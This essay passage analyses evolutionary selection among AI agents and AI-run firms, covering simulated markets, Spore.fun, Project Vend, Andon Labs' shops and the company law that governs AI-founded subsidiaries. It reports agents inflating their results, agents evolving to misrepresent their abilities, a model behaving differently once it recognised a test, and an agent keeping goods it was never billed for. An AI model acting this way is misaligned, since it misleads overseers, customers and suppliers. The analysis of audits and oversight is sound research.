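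Avida, a later system, rewards programs with extra processing time for carrying out logical operations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to test how a complex ability evolves. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the most complex one. It evolved from parts that were already useful for something else. But once programs can perform every rewarded operation, selection can improve little except efficiency.

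In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) call open-endedness, the continuing production of novelty, "long sought but rarely instantiated". They hope that groups of language-model agents will achieve open-endedness. Such agents can write new tools and skills for others to inherit and combine, and selection can come from markets and users instead of a fixed score.

Tierra is a reason for caution, because its evolution slowed down even though it had no fixed score either. Ray's programs had a very simple environment, though, in which only the other programs changed. AI-run firms in a market would keep encountering new products, technologies and customers, so they might not run out of problems to solve. But they would still need to inherit solutions reliably enough to build on them, and an open environment doesn't ensure that. Najarro and colleagues argue for running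 such experiments. No experiment with language-model agents has yet run long enough to compare with Tierra or Avida.

Vending-Bench 2 has a fixed goal and a limit on what an agent can earn. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times what GPT-6 Astra earns. Scores have risen steadily because developers have released new models, not because the simulated firms have evolved.

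### Capital, customers and law

In a simulated market, researchers could afford to compare founders chosen for their profits with founders chosen by lottery. Running two populations for 20 generations, each with 100 firms whose prompts differ slightly, would take 4,000 runs and cost roughly $12,000, based on DeepSeek's costs in AutoVend.

The researchers would still supply the capital. Every AutoVend run begins with 40,000 yuan, regardless of how earlier runs ended. A real firm would have to earn the money for a subsidiary or persuade an investor to provide it, and might prefer to spend its profits on its own growth. The simulation would assume a link between profit and offspring that is weak among human-run firms.

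Simulated customers are also simpler than real ones. Shi and colleagues based theirs on the sales of 99 real vending machines, and the simulation reproduced total sales in a later period to within 0.7%. But they chose the customers' sensitivity to price themselves. Over many generations, firms could adapt to that assumption and evolve prices that would fail with real customers.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognize a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes a Vending-Bench 2 run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the test. Claude suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Selection in such a test could favour agents that know how the test works or that don't notice they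 are being tested, and neither trait would help an agent run a shop with real customers.

These simulations also don't include courts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had never charged it for, and the only consequence was a higher balance. A real supplier could demand payment, refuse further orders or sue, and the owner might then be held responsible for every subsidiary that had inherited the behavior.

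## Selection among agents inside a firm and selection among firms

An owner who copies the most profitable firms may spread a bad habit, such as lying to suppliers, from one firm to the next. A bad habit can also spread inside a firm. A firm with dozens of agents can copy a sales agent that brings in many orders, give it more computing power, and shut down one that brings in few. It can select prompts and workflows the same way. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) covers the evolution of memory, skills, tools, workflows and whole teams of agents.

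*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluate-and-select" for systems that use task results to choose which agents or lineages continue. A firm run this way contains a Darwinian population if its agents differ and their copies keep the differences, even if the firm itself never reproduces.

### Paying for accuracy or for brevity

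Selection among agents can act quickly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions agents read before each task. An agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, mistakes cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

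Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. The second market didn't penalize accuracy, but agents that wrote less also got fewer answers right, so selection for brevity also lowered accuracy. One of the evolved prompts began "You are a silent calculator". The agents didn't know the rules, had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't have planned these changes.

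Pilgrim and colleagues also ran the control that the donor game lacked, replacing two randomly chosen agents each round. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. Rewriting prompts therefore doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all 20 final agents descended from one founding agent, which never happened in the control.

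A firm that charged its departments for computing could make its agents worse in the same way. The firm would probably notice if nine in ten answers were wrong, but it might miss a slow decline in work that nobody checks.

### Two firms with ten agents each

Suppose two AI-run firms, A and B, have ten agents each. Two agents in A and eight in B inflate their own measured results, for instance by counting orders that customers later cancel. Each firm copies its inflating agents 1.2 times as often as its honest ones, because their results look better. But A's reports are more reliable, so it makes better decisions, expands faster, and copies each kind of agent three times as often as B does.

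| | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, inflating | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Agents that each honest agent leaves, including itself | 15 | 5 | – |
| Agents that each inflating agent leaves, including itself | 18 | 6 | – |
| Agents afterwards | 156 | 58 | 214 |
| Of these, inflating | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Change in the inflating share | 20% to 23% | 80% to 83% | 50% to 39% |

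Inflating agents become more common in each firm but less common overall, because most of the agents now belong to the more honest firm. The Price equation can separate the two effects if we split its selection term into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) / w̄ + E[Cov_k(w, z)] / w̄

For each agent, z is 1 if it inflates its results and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the number of copies it leaves. Z and W are the averages of z and w within a firm, and w̄ is the average of w across all agents. In the between-firm part, Cov(W, Z) measures whether firms with a larger share of inflating agents expand more. In the within-firm part, Cov_k(w, z) measures whether inflating agents in firm k leave more copies than their honest colleagues, and E averages this over the firms. The equation takes this form when firms start at the same size and copies are faithful.

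In the example, the between-firm part is −0.137 and the within-firm part is 0.030. Together they lower the inflating share by about 11 percentage points.

The overall share of inflating agents would rise instead of falling if A copied each kind of agent less than about 1.36 times as often as B. If the two firms copied agents equally often, the share would rise from 50% to 55%. With A still copying agents three times as often as B, the share would also rise if inflating agents left more than about 1.86 times as many copies as honest ones within each firm.

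Even with the original numbers, the improvement doesn't last. If both firms keep copying at the same rates, the inflating share falls to about 33% by the third round, then rises and passes 50% in the eighth. By then nearly all agents belong to A, so selection between firms has little effect, while inflating agents continue to gain share inside A.

New firms could restore the difference. If each of A's 156 agents founded a firm staffed only by its own copies, 36 of those firms would have only inflating agents and 120 only honest ones. No firm would then vary internally, so all selection would be between firms. Founding each firm from a single agent is the narrowest bottleneck possible. Ryan, in *Evolution of genetic bottleneck*, expects a similar shift in a model of evolving collectives. As bottlenecks narrow, the link between traits and fitness should weaken among the parts and strengthen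 among the collectives.

### Small groups and large ones

Small groups also differ more from one another by chance. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games in which each player could gain at the group's expense. The users had asked their assistants for either selfish or collective strategies and tended to copy other users who earned more.

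In a game about sharing a natural resource, 56% of users ended up with collective strategies in groups of four, compared with 19% in groups of 64. The groups of four achieved 91% of the possible gain in welfare, and the groups of 64 achieved 15%. The difference was similar in a game about paying for a public good. In a third game, where a group had to reach a minimum number of contributors, selfish strategies prevailed at both sizes, although the smaller groups did better.

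Willis and colleagues think selection between groups probably explains the advantage of small groups. If half of all users prefer collective strategies, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, and their success gives others a reason to copy them. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of them. Large AI-run firms that drew their agents at random from the same supply would likewise be too similar for selection between them to have much effect.

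Whether selection favours an agent also depends on which agents it is compared with. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which a group must collect enough contributions to reach a target. When selection compared only players within a single group, it favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. At a risk level of 0.9, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups whose model was chosen at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at moderate and high risk. A firm that ranks agents only against their own teammates may therefore reward those that contribute least to the team, and ranking them across the whole company might help.

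### Whether the firm makes a difference

The between-firm part of the equation can be positive even when firms have no effect on copying. In the version where A and B copy agents equally often, the number of copies an agent leaves depends only on whether it inflates its results. The between-firm part is still 0.016, because B has more of the agents that leave the most copies.

Contextual analysis, a method proposed by the biologists Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth, deals with this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, it estimates how much a group's character helps predict its members' fitness once their own traits are taken into account. Here the firm's character would add nothing to the prediction. But Heisler and Damuth warned that the method can't show causes by itself. If A had expanded faster only because it had a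 rich founder, the analysis would still associate its growth with honest agents. Researchers would have to compare many firms, or change the share of inflating agents in some of them and observe the effect.

### How a firm can stop its agents from competing

An animal's body de-Darwinizes its cells, meaning it limits selection among them. In a work with colleagues, Dennett describes this as a population's movement away from the paradigm cases. The single-celled ancestors of animals competed to reproduce. Cells in a body mostly don't, unless they become cancerous, so α is low. S is also low, because a cell's reproduction depends more on its position than on its own character.

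Michod (2022) suggests that a protected germ line and the policing of cells may have been among the first true functions of the group as a whole. Honey bee workers also police each other by eating most of the eggs that other workers lay.

An AI-run firm can suppress competition more directly. Within one firm, the covariance between inflating results and leaving copies is

p(1 − p)d

where p is the share of agents that inflate their results and d is the number of extra copies an inflating agent leaves. If either p(1 − p) or d is zero, there is no selection for inflating inside the firm.

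A shared template makes p either 0 or 1, because all agents are alike. But if A used its agent with the best measured results as the template, it might well pick one of the two that inflate, and every agent in the firm would then inflate too. Selection inside the firm could no longer correct the mistake, so the firm's owner or competition from other firms would have to.

With central copying, head office decides how many buying or sales agents the firm needs and makes them from a master copy, regardless of how well the existing agents perform. This reduces d to zero. If new firms also start from the master copy, they don't inherit habits that have spread among the parent's working agents.

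Central copying works less well if agents can influence which of them count as important. In a related objection to Godfrey-Smith's S, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that selection can build on relations that animals actively create, such as a termite's place in its mound and colony, even though these aren't part of the animal's intrinsic character. An agent that could get itself assigned to a growing department might similarly gain copies through its position.

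Audits reduce d by catching inflating agents before the firm copies them. In the example, removing one inflating agent in six would cancel their advantage, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. The auditor must also be independent of the agents. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, another 2026 paper, on programs that control physical machines, recommends comparing each new version with an unchanged parent under the same conditions. It also recommends testing any change to the evaluator on a separate set of tasks, so that scores don't rise just because the evaluator has become more lenient.

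None of these measures stops an agent from learning to inflate its results. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 bidding scenarios where the client couldn't see their true abilities, costs or limits. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, agents that rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In the Price equation, such a change belongs to the transmission term, because it doesn't depend on which agents the firm copies. A firm may therefore need audits even if it copies all its agents centrally from an honest template.

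### What a firm loses by suppressing competition

A firm that stops its agents from competing could lose a useful way to improve them. Ren and colleagues tested an alternative called ELITE. In each generation, a coding agent proposes several changes to its own program and creates a separate version for each. ELITE then inspects the code of these versions and combines the compatible changes into a single successor. Basic checks confirm that the program runs, but ELITE never uses scores on coding tasks to decide what to keep.

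On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects parents partly by their scores, reached 86.7%, and a similar system reached 88.3%. Both gaps amount to fewer than two of the 60 tasks. ELITE also took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine. At least for coding, a firm might give up most competition among its agents with little loss in performance. Inspection may not work as well for a sales agent, whose success depends on customers as well as on its code.

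### Intel's memory chips and microprocessors

Selection inside a firm can also help the firm. Intel began in 1968 as a maker of memory chips, and Burgelman (1991) notes in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* that it had long thought of itself as "the DRAM company". In 1985 Intel decided to stop making DRAM, the type of memory chip that holds the data a computer is working on.

By then, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*, DRAM had been only a minor part of Intel's product mix for five years, and products based on microprocessor technology had become its core business. Yet the company still believed that DRAM was critical. *Intel Corporation's Internal Ecology of Strategy Making (Abridged)* (Burgelman and Christensen, 2015) describes Intel's business lines as competing for resources inside the company. Such competition can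 change a company's business before its leaders revise their view of what that business is.

The management scholar Richard Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, places more emphasis on outside competition and executives' decisions. Japanese factories made memory chips with fewer defects and at lower cost. Intel was closing plants and laying off workers when its leaders began to discuss leaving the memory business, and a profitable, growing microprocessor business made the choice easier. The two accounts are compatible, since internal competition could have shrunk the DRAM business before managers closed it.

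Intel's business lines were a very weak Darwinian population, because there were only a few and they grew or shrank instead of having offspring. The case is therefore closer to sorting than to cumulative selection. But it shows that competition for resources inside a firm can favour what the firm needs. Microprocessors earned money from customers outside Intel, whereas the inflating agents in A and B do well only because their firms measure the wrong thing.

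### More agents or more firms

"Group selection" can refer to two processes. Damuth and Heisler distinguished them in 1988, and the philosopher Samir Okasha developed the distinction in a 2006 book. In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), a group's fitness is the number of offspring its members leave. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), it is the number of new groups the group produces.

Suppose firm C has ten agents that inflate their results and firm D has ten honest ones. C grows to 100 agents but founds no other firm. D stays at ten agents and founds three firms of ten honest agents each. Now 71% of the 140 agents inflate their results, but only one of the five firms (20%) has inflating agents. C is fitter than D if we count agents, but less fit if we count firms.

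Only in MLS2 are firms themselves members of a Darwinian population. The example of A and B is MLS1, since neither firm founds another and their success matters only through the number of agents they end up with. Willis and colleagues' simulation is also MLS1, because its groups broke up after each game and never produced new ones. AI-run firms could therefore strongly influence how agents evolve without evolving as firms.

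*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes closer to MLS2. It treats a group of coding agents as the unit of evolution, and each parent group produces an offspring group whose members draw on the whole parent group's experience. However, the researchers' program selects and copies the groups, whereas an AI-run firm would need money and a legal identity for each new firm.

Okasha suggests that MLS1 may come early in the evolution of a new kind of individual and MLS2 later, once groups reproduce as wholes. Some close partnerships never reproduce this way. Godfrey-Smith discusses acacia trees that house ants in return for protection. Both the trees and the ants reproduce, but a new tree usually doesn't get its ants from its parent's colony, so the partnership doesn't reproduce as a unit. Similarly, an AI-run firm that rented all its agents from a platform could found another firm, but the new firm's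 agents would come from the platform, without the habits that had evolved among the parent's agents.

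## Self-funding agents and AI-run shops in real markets

Researchers pay for each new generation of agents in laboratory experiments, but agents in Spore.fun, a live experiment that began on 25 December 2024, had to raise the money from cryptocurrency traders. Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala Network, which rents out computing, built Spore.fun. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it over four months in *Spore in the Wild*. They analysed 17,214 posts by the first agent on the social network X, traced its descendants through public transaction records, and held two interviews with the developers.

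Each agent used a large language model and had a memory, a cryptocurrency wallet and a file of settings that served as its genome. It launched a meme coin, a token people buy mainly to speculate on its price, and then posted on X to attract buyers. It paid for its computing with the proceeds. An agent could reproduce if its token's valuation reached $500,000. If that didn't happen within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shut down and its remaining money went into a common fund.

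An agent reproduced by copying its settings file, randomly changing some settings, such as how often it posted, and starting one or more offspring with the new file. Each offspring then launched its own token.

A valuation of $500,000 is much easier to reach than earnings of $500,000. The valuation is the latest price multiplied by the total number of tokens that will ever exist, so a token with a supply of one billion reaches $500,000 when it trades at a twentieth of a cent. In May 2025 the first agent's token had a market value of $1.1 million, but the agent's wallet held about $114,000.

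The first agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. On 18 May 2025 only the first agent was still alive.

### Snipers and the launch code

Bots and human traders known as "snipers" watched the wallets that paid for token launches and bought up a new token's first supply within seconds. This shut out ordinary buyers and drained the money that the new agent needed.

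The developers responded by rewriting the launch code. The second version spread the money over seven trial launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. This penalized ordinary buyers, who complained. The third version launched one trial token after another, abandoned any with suspicious early purchases, and announced a token's address only once its buyers looked genuine.

The developers designed the new launch methods, the most important improvement in Spore.fun, although Hu and Rong describe this arms race as an evolutionary adaptation. The methods didn't come from random changes to the agents' settings, and a new agent would have received the improved code whichever agent was its parent. The improvement therefore belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not to selection. Phala, which sells the computing that the agents used, advertises that they "evolve without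 human intervention", but the developers' own account contradicts this.

Hu and Rong also write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1". This conflicts with their count of births, in which the first generation consists of the first agent, the only one that survived. They don't explain the discrepancy. They may have counted Adam and Eve as generation one, but both tokens attracted large sums almost immediately, and both agents stayed active long enough to develop different characters. They may instead have meant the first version of the launch code, whose tokens could have failed before any agent was established. The birth count comes from a family tree on a fan wiki, which might leave out failed launches.

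### How Darwinian Spore.fun was

The table scores Spore.fun on Lewontin's three conditions and on Godfrey-Smith's remaining parameters.

| Condition | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Variation (V) | All agents used the same language model, but their memories differed and offspring could get changed settings | Present but narrow |
| Inheritance (H) | Offspring received their parent's settings, but Hu and Rong didn't measure how closely they behaved like the parent | Likely but unmeasured |
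| Differences in reproduction | At least two of the six agents in generation three had no offspring, and neither did three of the four in generation four | Met |
| Success due to an agent's own character (S) | Hype and snipers had large effects | Low |
| Smooth fitness landscape (C) | There were too few agents to compare similar settings | Unknown |
| Competition to reproduce (α) | Agents sought money from the same traders, but excitement about one token may have helped others | Unclear |

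At best, then, Spore.fun was a minimal Darwinian population. Its main weakness was low S. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money flowed into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed, before traders could have known much about either agent. Traders were probably buying because of the excitement around the first agent.

The agents had fewer offspring as the experiment went on. The two agents in generation two averaged 3 offspring each, the six in generation three averaged 0.67, and the four in generation four averaged 0.25. The market for meme coins also slumped, so this decline doesn't prove that later agents were worse. A dollar threshold for reproducing is easier to reach in a boom than in a slump, so it can't measure whether agents improved between the two.

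The population was also too small for selection to work well. In a generation of six, an inherited trait has to raise the number of offspring by more than about 17% to outweigh chance. The first agent outlived all its descendants, but, like Andon Market, it may have attracted attention partly because it was the first of its kind.

Hu and Rong acknowledge that five generations were too few to demonstrate open-ended evolution. They hope that an open environment, with real traders and constant news, will keep producing novelty past the point where closed systems such as Tierra stalled. The environment did keep changing, but unpredictable change also makes inheritance less useful, because settings that suit one month's traders may not suit the next month's.

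### What Adam and Eve could pass on

Adam and Eve started with identical code, so random changes to the settings did not cause the differences between them. After about two weeks, when a developer proposed letting the community add "DNA" to their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its children, while Eve welcomed the idea.

Hu and Rong attribute the difference to memory. Each agent stored the replies and mentions it received on X, and these influenced what the language model wrote next. This is plausible, but a language model can also give different answers to the same question by chance. A researcher could have separated the two explanations by putting the proposal to each agent many times, then repeating the test after swapping the agents' memories.

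Reproduction, as Hu and Rong describe it, copied the settings, so an attitude stored only in memory would not normally have reached the next generation. In this case a human, Tong, passed it on by writing a memo called "Adam-left / Eve-right", which set different rules for the two families. Adam's descendants would launch without protection against snipers, in the hope of a few spectacular successes among many failures. Eve's would accept proposals from humans, limit how much any one person could contribute, and set aside fixed shares of their money for particular purposes.

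The memo could still count as a route of inheritance, since Godfrey-Smith accepts unusual causal routes from parent to offspring. But it was a single decision by a developer, who could have given both families the same rules. Hu and Rong call the split "a form of cultural speciation", which is a strong claim to base on two agents. They don't compare how the two families behaved afterwards, so we can't tell whether the difference lasted.

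The developers could have made inheritance more direct by copying each parent's memory, but the offspring would then have inherited whatever strangers had put there. Trolls on X found that an agent would start repeating an insult if they repeated it often enough. If customers could write to an AI-run firm's memory, that memory would be similarly unreliable to pass on.

### Project Vend

Spore.fun's agents had traders but no customers in the usual sense. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, a test of an AI-run shop selling real goods. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without Claudius's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

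The shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but went back to offering them within days. A copy of a firm that drops a better policy this quickly is unlikely to keep the policy either.

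Anthropic's December 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend* describes a much better business, with few loss-making weeks. Anthropic and Andon Labs had given Claudius newer models, better prompts, customer records and a display of what each item had cost. They also made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes.

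They also appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

People made all of these changes, so the improvement was designed, as it was in Spore.fun. It is also hard to tell how much each cause contributed, because Anthropic kept changing the set-up and its employees, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Claudius still needed help with more than deliveries. For example, it was ready to agree a price for onions months in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

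### The shop and the café

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna, has done worse. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), just over $60,000 of its original $100,000 remained after about five months. It had taken in about $20,000 and spent about as much on Claude. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was "down $62,000" after four months, which would have left $38,000. But $62,000 was probably the amount left, because a reporter who visited in September also put the balance at $60,000, according to Slashdot.

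Even the lower figure for losses probably omits some costs. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If both the rent and the AI costs had come out of Luna's budget, only about $2,000 would have been left for wages, stock and decoration, so Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some costs separately.

Luna's shop also appears to be falling well short of breaking even. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's, gives Luna's estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, but its revenue works out at about $130 a day. High prices may be one reason, since etailment found a history book priced at $48 that normally costs $25.

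Accounts differ on how much of the business Luna runs. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it lacks a tool or is unsure about strategy. But one employee told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Another told The New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. According to etailment, Andon Labs has stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

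Andon Labs' café in Stockholm started well. Its AI manager, Mona, went live on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports more than $4,000 in revenue over 14 days. Mona made two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 free coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes both payments, they make up almost a third of it.

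The café took in an average of about $286 a day in its first two weeks, but sales later fell. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the café spent at least as much on its AI model as it took in. With fewer than ten purchases a day, customers would have to spend an average of more than $28 each to match the early sales. Early customers may have come mainly out of curiosity.

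### Whether any of these businesses has founded another

No Andon Labs business is known to have founded another. The closest case is Claudius, which by December 2025 had a second vending machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. But these were new outlets of one business, and Anthropic reports their profits together. Anthropic opened them because employees elsewhere felt left out and asked for them, before the business had shown that it could pay for itself. Anthropic jokes that Claudius couldn't yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items at the time.

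People also decided to open the other businesses. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* describes how Andon Labs persuaded Anthropic and xAI to let it install AI-run vending machines. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, the company writes that it launches and scales "autonomous organizations". It opened the café in the same month as the San Francisco shop, too soon for the shop's results to have influenced the decision. Mona runs on Gemini instead of Claude, so the café didn't inherit the shop's model.

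The businesses do share a structure. According to Fortune, each has a lead agent that acts as chief executive and other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. But this structure comes from Andon Labs, which can apply what it learns in one business to all the others, much as the stationery chain's head office could.

Sales don't decide which of these businesses survive, either. Andon Labs plans to keep the San Francisco shop open for all three years of its lease, according to Entrepreneur. The shop is losing about $8,000 a month, and at that rate Luna's money would run out in the spring of 2027, roughly two years before the lease ends. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. A shop that serves as marketing or research can be worth keeping even if it never makes a profit.

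Andon Labs might not choose which agent to copy based on profit, either. Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had earned more in tests, but he welcomes Luna's kindness to its staff.

### Conway's Automaton and other claims of self-funding

Sigil Wen's Automaton project, which he announced in early 2026, has more ambitious aims. In the project's public description, Wen defines an automaton as an AI agent that runs continuously, improves and copies itself, and needs no human operator. It must also earn enough to cover its own costs: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An agent that met this definition would be much closer to a member of a Darwinian population than Luna is, because how long it lasted and how often it reproduced would both depend on its earnings.

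The evidence that any agent meets the definition is weak. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of a February interview with Wen, reports that thousands of agents were already running and upgrading themselves. These are a founder's claims about his own product, and they omit what matters most for selection, which is how many of the agents were copies made by other agents and how many earned more than they spent. The only sum of money in the summary's main points is the $1,000 of server credit that agents reportedly used up within minutes. COAI Research's *Position*, which is about the risks of such agents, calls the project's claim provocative and attributes it to the developers.

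Wen also describes a good deal of human help. He writes that he has bought more servers for the project's cloud service, and he invites other programmers to improve the code. If every agent received those improvements, they would be designed changes, like Spore.fun's new launch code.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider self-supporting agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge that the evidence is incomplete. In several tests, agents produced work worth more than it cost to run them. Most such tests, however, give an agent one isolated task at a time, whereas a business has to find work continuously and deal with changing prices, customers and platform rules. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent that keeps revising its strategy may adapt too closely to short-term results and lose methods that used to work.

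An AI-run shop would have to do more than break even to reproduce. If Luna's shop covered its costs, it could stay open indefinitely, but it would need another $100,000 and somebody willing to sign another lease to open a similar shop. A purely digital agent needs far less capital, so it might be able to reproduce sooner.

To test Wen's claims, researchers would need a record of who started each agent, what it received from outside customers, what it spent, and which agents it started. The record would have to list transfers from owners separately from sales. Otherwise, an agent whose owner kept adding money to its account could seem successful and start many others without ever having a customer.

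## Company law, banks and platforms as machinery of reproduction

Even with $100,000 to spare, an AI-run shop could not found another shop on its own. A government has to register the new company, a bank has to open its account, and suppliers have to accept it as a customer. The shop would be a scaffolded reproducer, like a virus, because it would rely on outside machinery to reproduce. This dependence wouldn't by itself rule out evolution. But the people who run registers and banks can refuse applications or change the rules, which gives them some control over how many AI-run firms multiply and which ones do.

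### Founding one subsidiary

Suppose the agents in an AI-run stationery shop want to found a subsidiary with its own money. The table lists the steps for a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware, where many American companies register, and for a private limited company in the UK.

| Step | Delaware LLC | UK private limited company | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A short certificate with the company's name and its registered agent | An application that names directors, shareholders and anyone with significant control | The state or the agent in Delaware, Companies House in the UK |
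| Responsible persons | A human contact, whose name stays off the certificate | At least one human director, who must pass an identity check | The same bodies, and any human who declines the role |
| Tax number | The application must name a human "responsible party" | The tax authority issues one after registration | Mainly the US tax authority, the IRS |
| Bank account | The bank must identify a human who controls the company and anyone who owns 25% or more | The bank must identify anyone who owns more than 25%, or failing that a senior manager | Any bank |
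| Payment processing | Similar identity checks, plus limits on the type of business | Much the same | The processor and the card networks |
| Computing and platform accounts | Usually contact details and a means of payment | Much the same | Each provider, at any time |

Software can fill in most of these forms, but several of them need a human's name. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. Since 18 November 2025, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, new directors have also had to prove their identity, a check an AI agent can't pass. However, one person can direct any number of companies and needs to pass the check only once, so a single willing director could serve a hundred subsidiaries. Directors have legal duties, and courts can ban them, which should make people hesitate to lend their names to firms they don't supervise.

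Delaware requires much less. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that an LLC's certificate needs little more than the details of its registered agent, who accepts legal papers on its behalf. State law also requires the company to give this agent the name of a human contact, but the contact need not own or manage any part of the company. The stationery shop can be the subsidiary's only owner. An AI-run firm would find it easier to found LLCs than corporations, because a Delaware corporation must have human directors.

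The bank account is probably the hardest step, because a bank can turn a customer away even when the documents are in order. But there are many banks. If each one accepted a fifth of AI-run applicants, independently of the others, the chance of finding an account after ten attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰

which is about 89%. The real chance would be lower, since banks tend to refuse customers for the same reasons. A firm that Companies House rejects can't try a second British register, although it can try another country.

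A bank or cloud provider can also refuse a firm later, by closing its account years after opening it, just as X could have shut out Spore.fun's agents. A firm needs registration mainly when it is founded, but it needs payments and computing for as long as it runs.

Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that registering a company can't free agents from this dependence, because even a shell company relies on human directors or beneficiaries. Xu proposes using blockchains instead, which are shared ledgers that no single organization controls. An agent could create its own cryptographic keys without anyone's permission, use them to hold money, and bid for computing time from hardware owners. Programs on the blockchain would hold each payment until the work was done.

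An agent could then start another agent without going to a bank. But this is a proposal, and it suits digital services better than shops. Our stationery shop would still need a lease, and most of its customers would want to pay by card. Xu also suggests that agents without assets could borrow against their record of completed work, but this wouldn't help a new firm without one.

### Companies with no members

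The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks company law already allows software to run a company with no human owner. His 2014 essay *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* suggests that an LLC with no members (owners) could give legal standing to software that earns and spends its own money.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to put software in control of an LLC. A founder registers the LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever the software decides. Next, the founder transfers the necessary equipment and intellectual property to the company, and finally resigns. The company now has no members, but the software can still buy property and make contracts in the company's name.

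The main dispute is about the founder's resignation. According to Bayern, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) argues that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Scherer also thinks the statute's use of "him or her" for managers is a sign that legislators wanted humans in charge.

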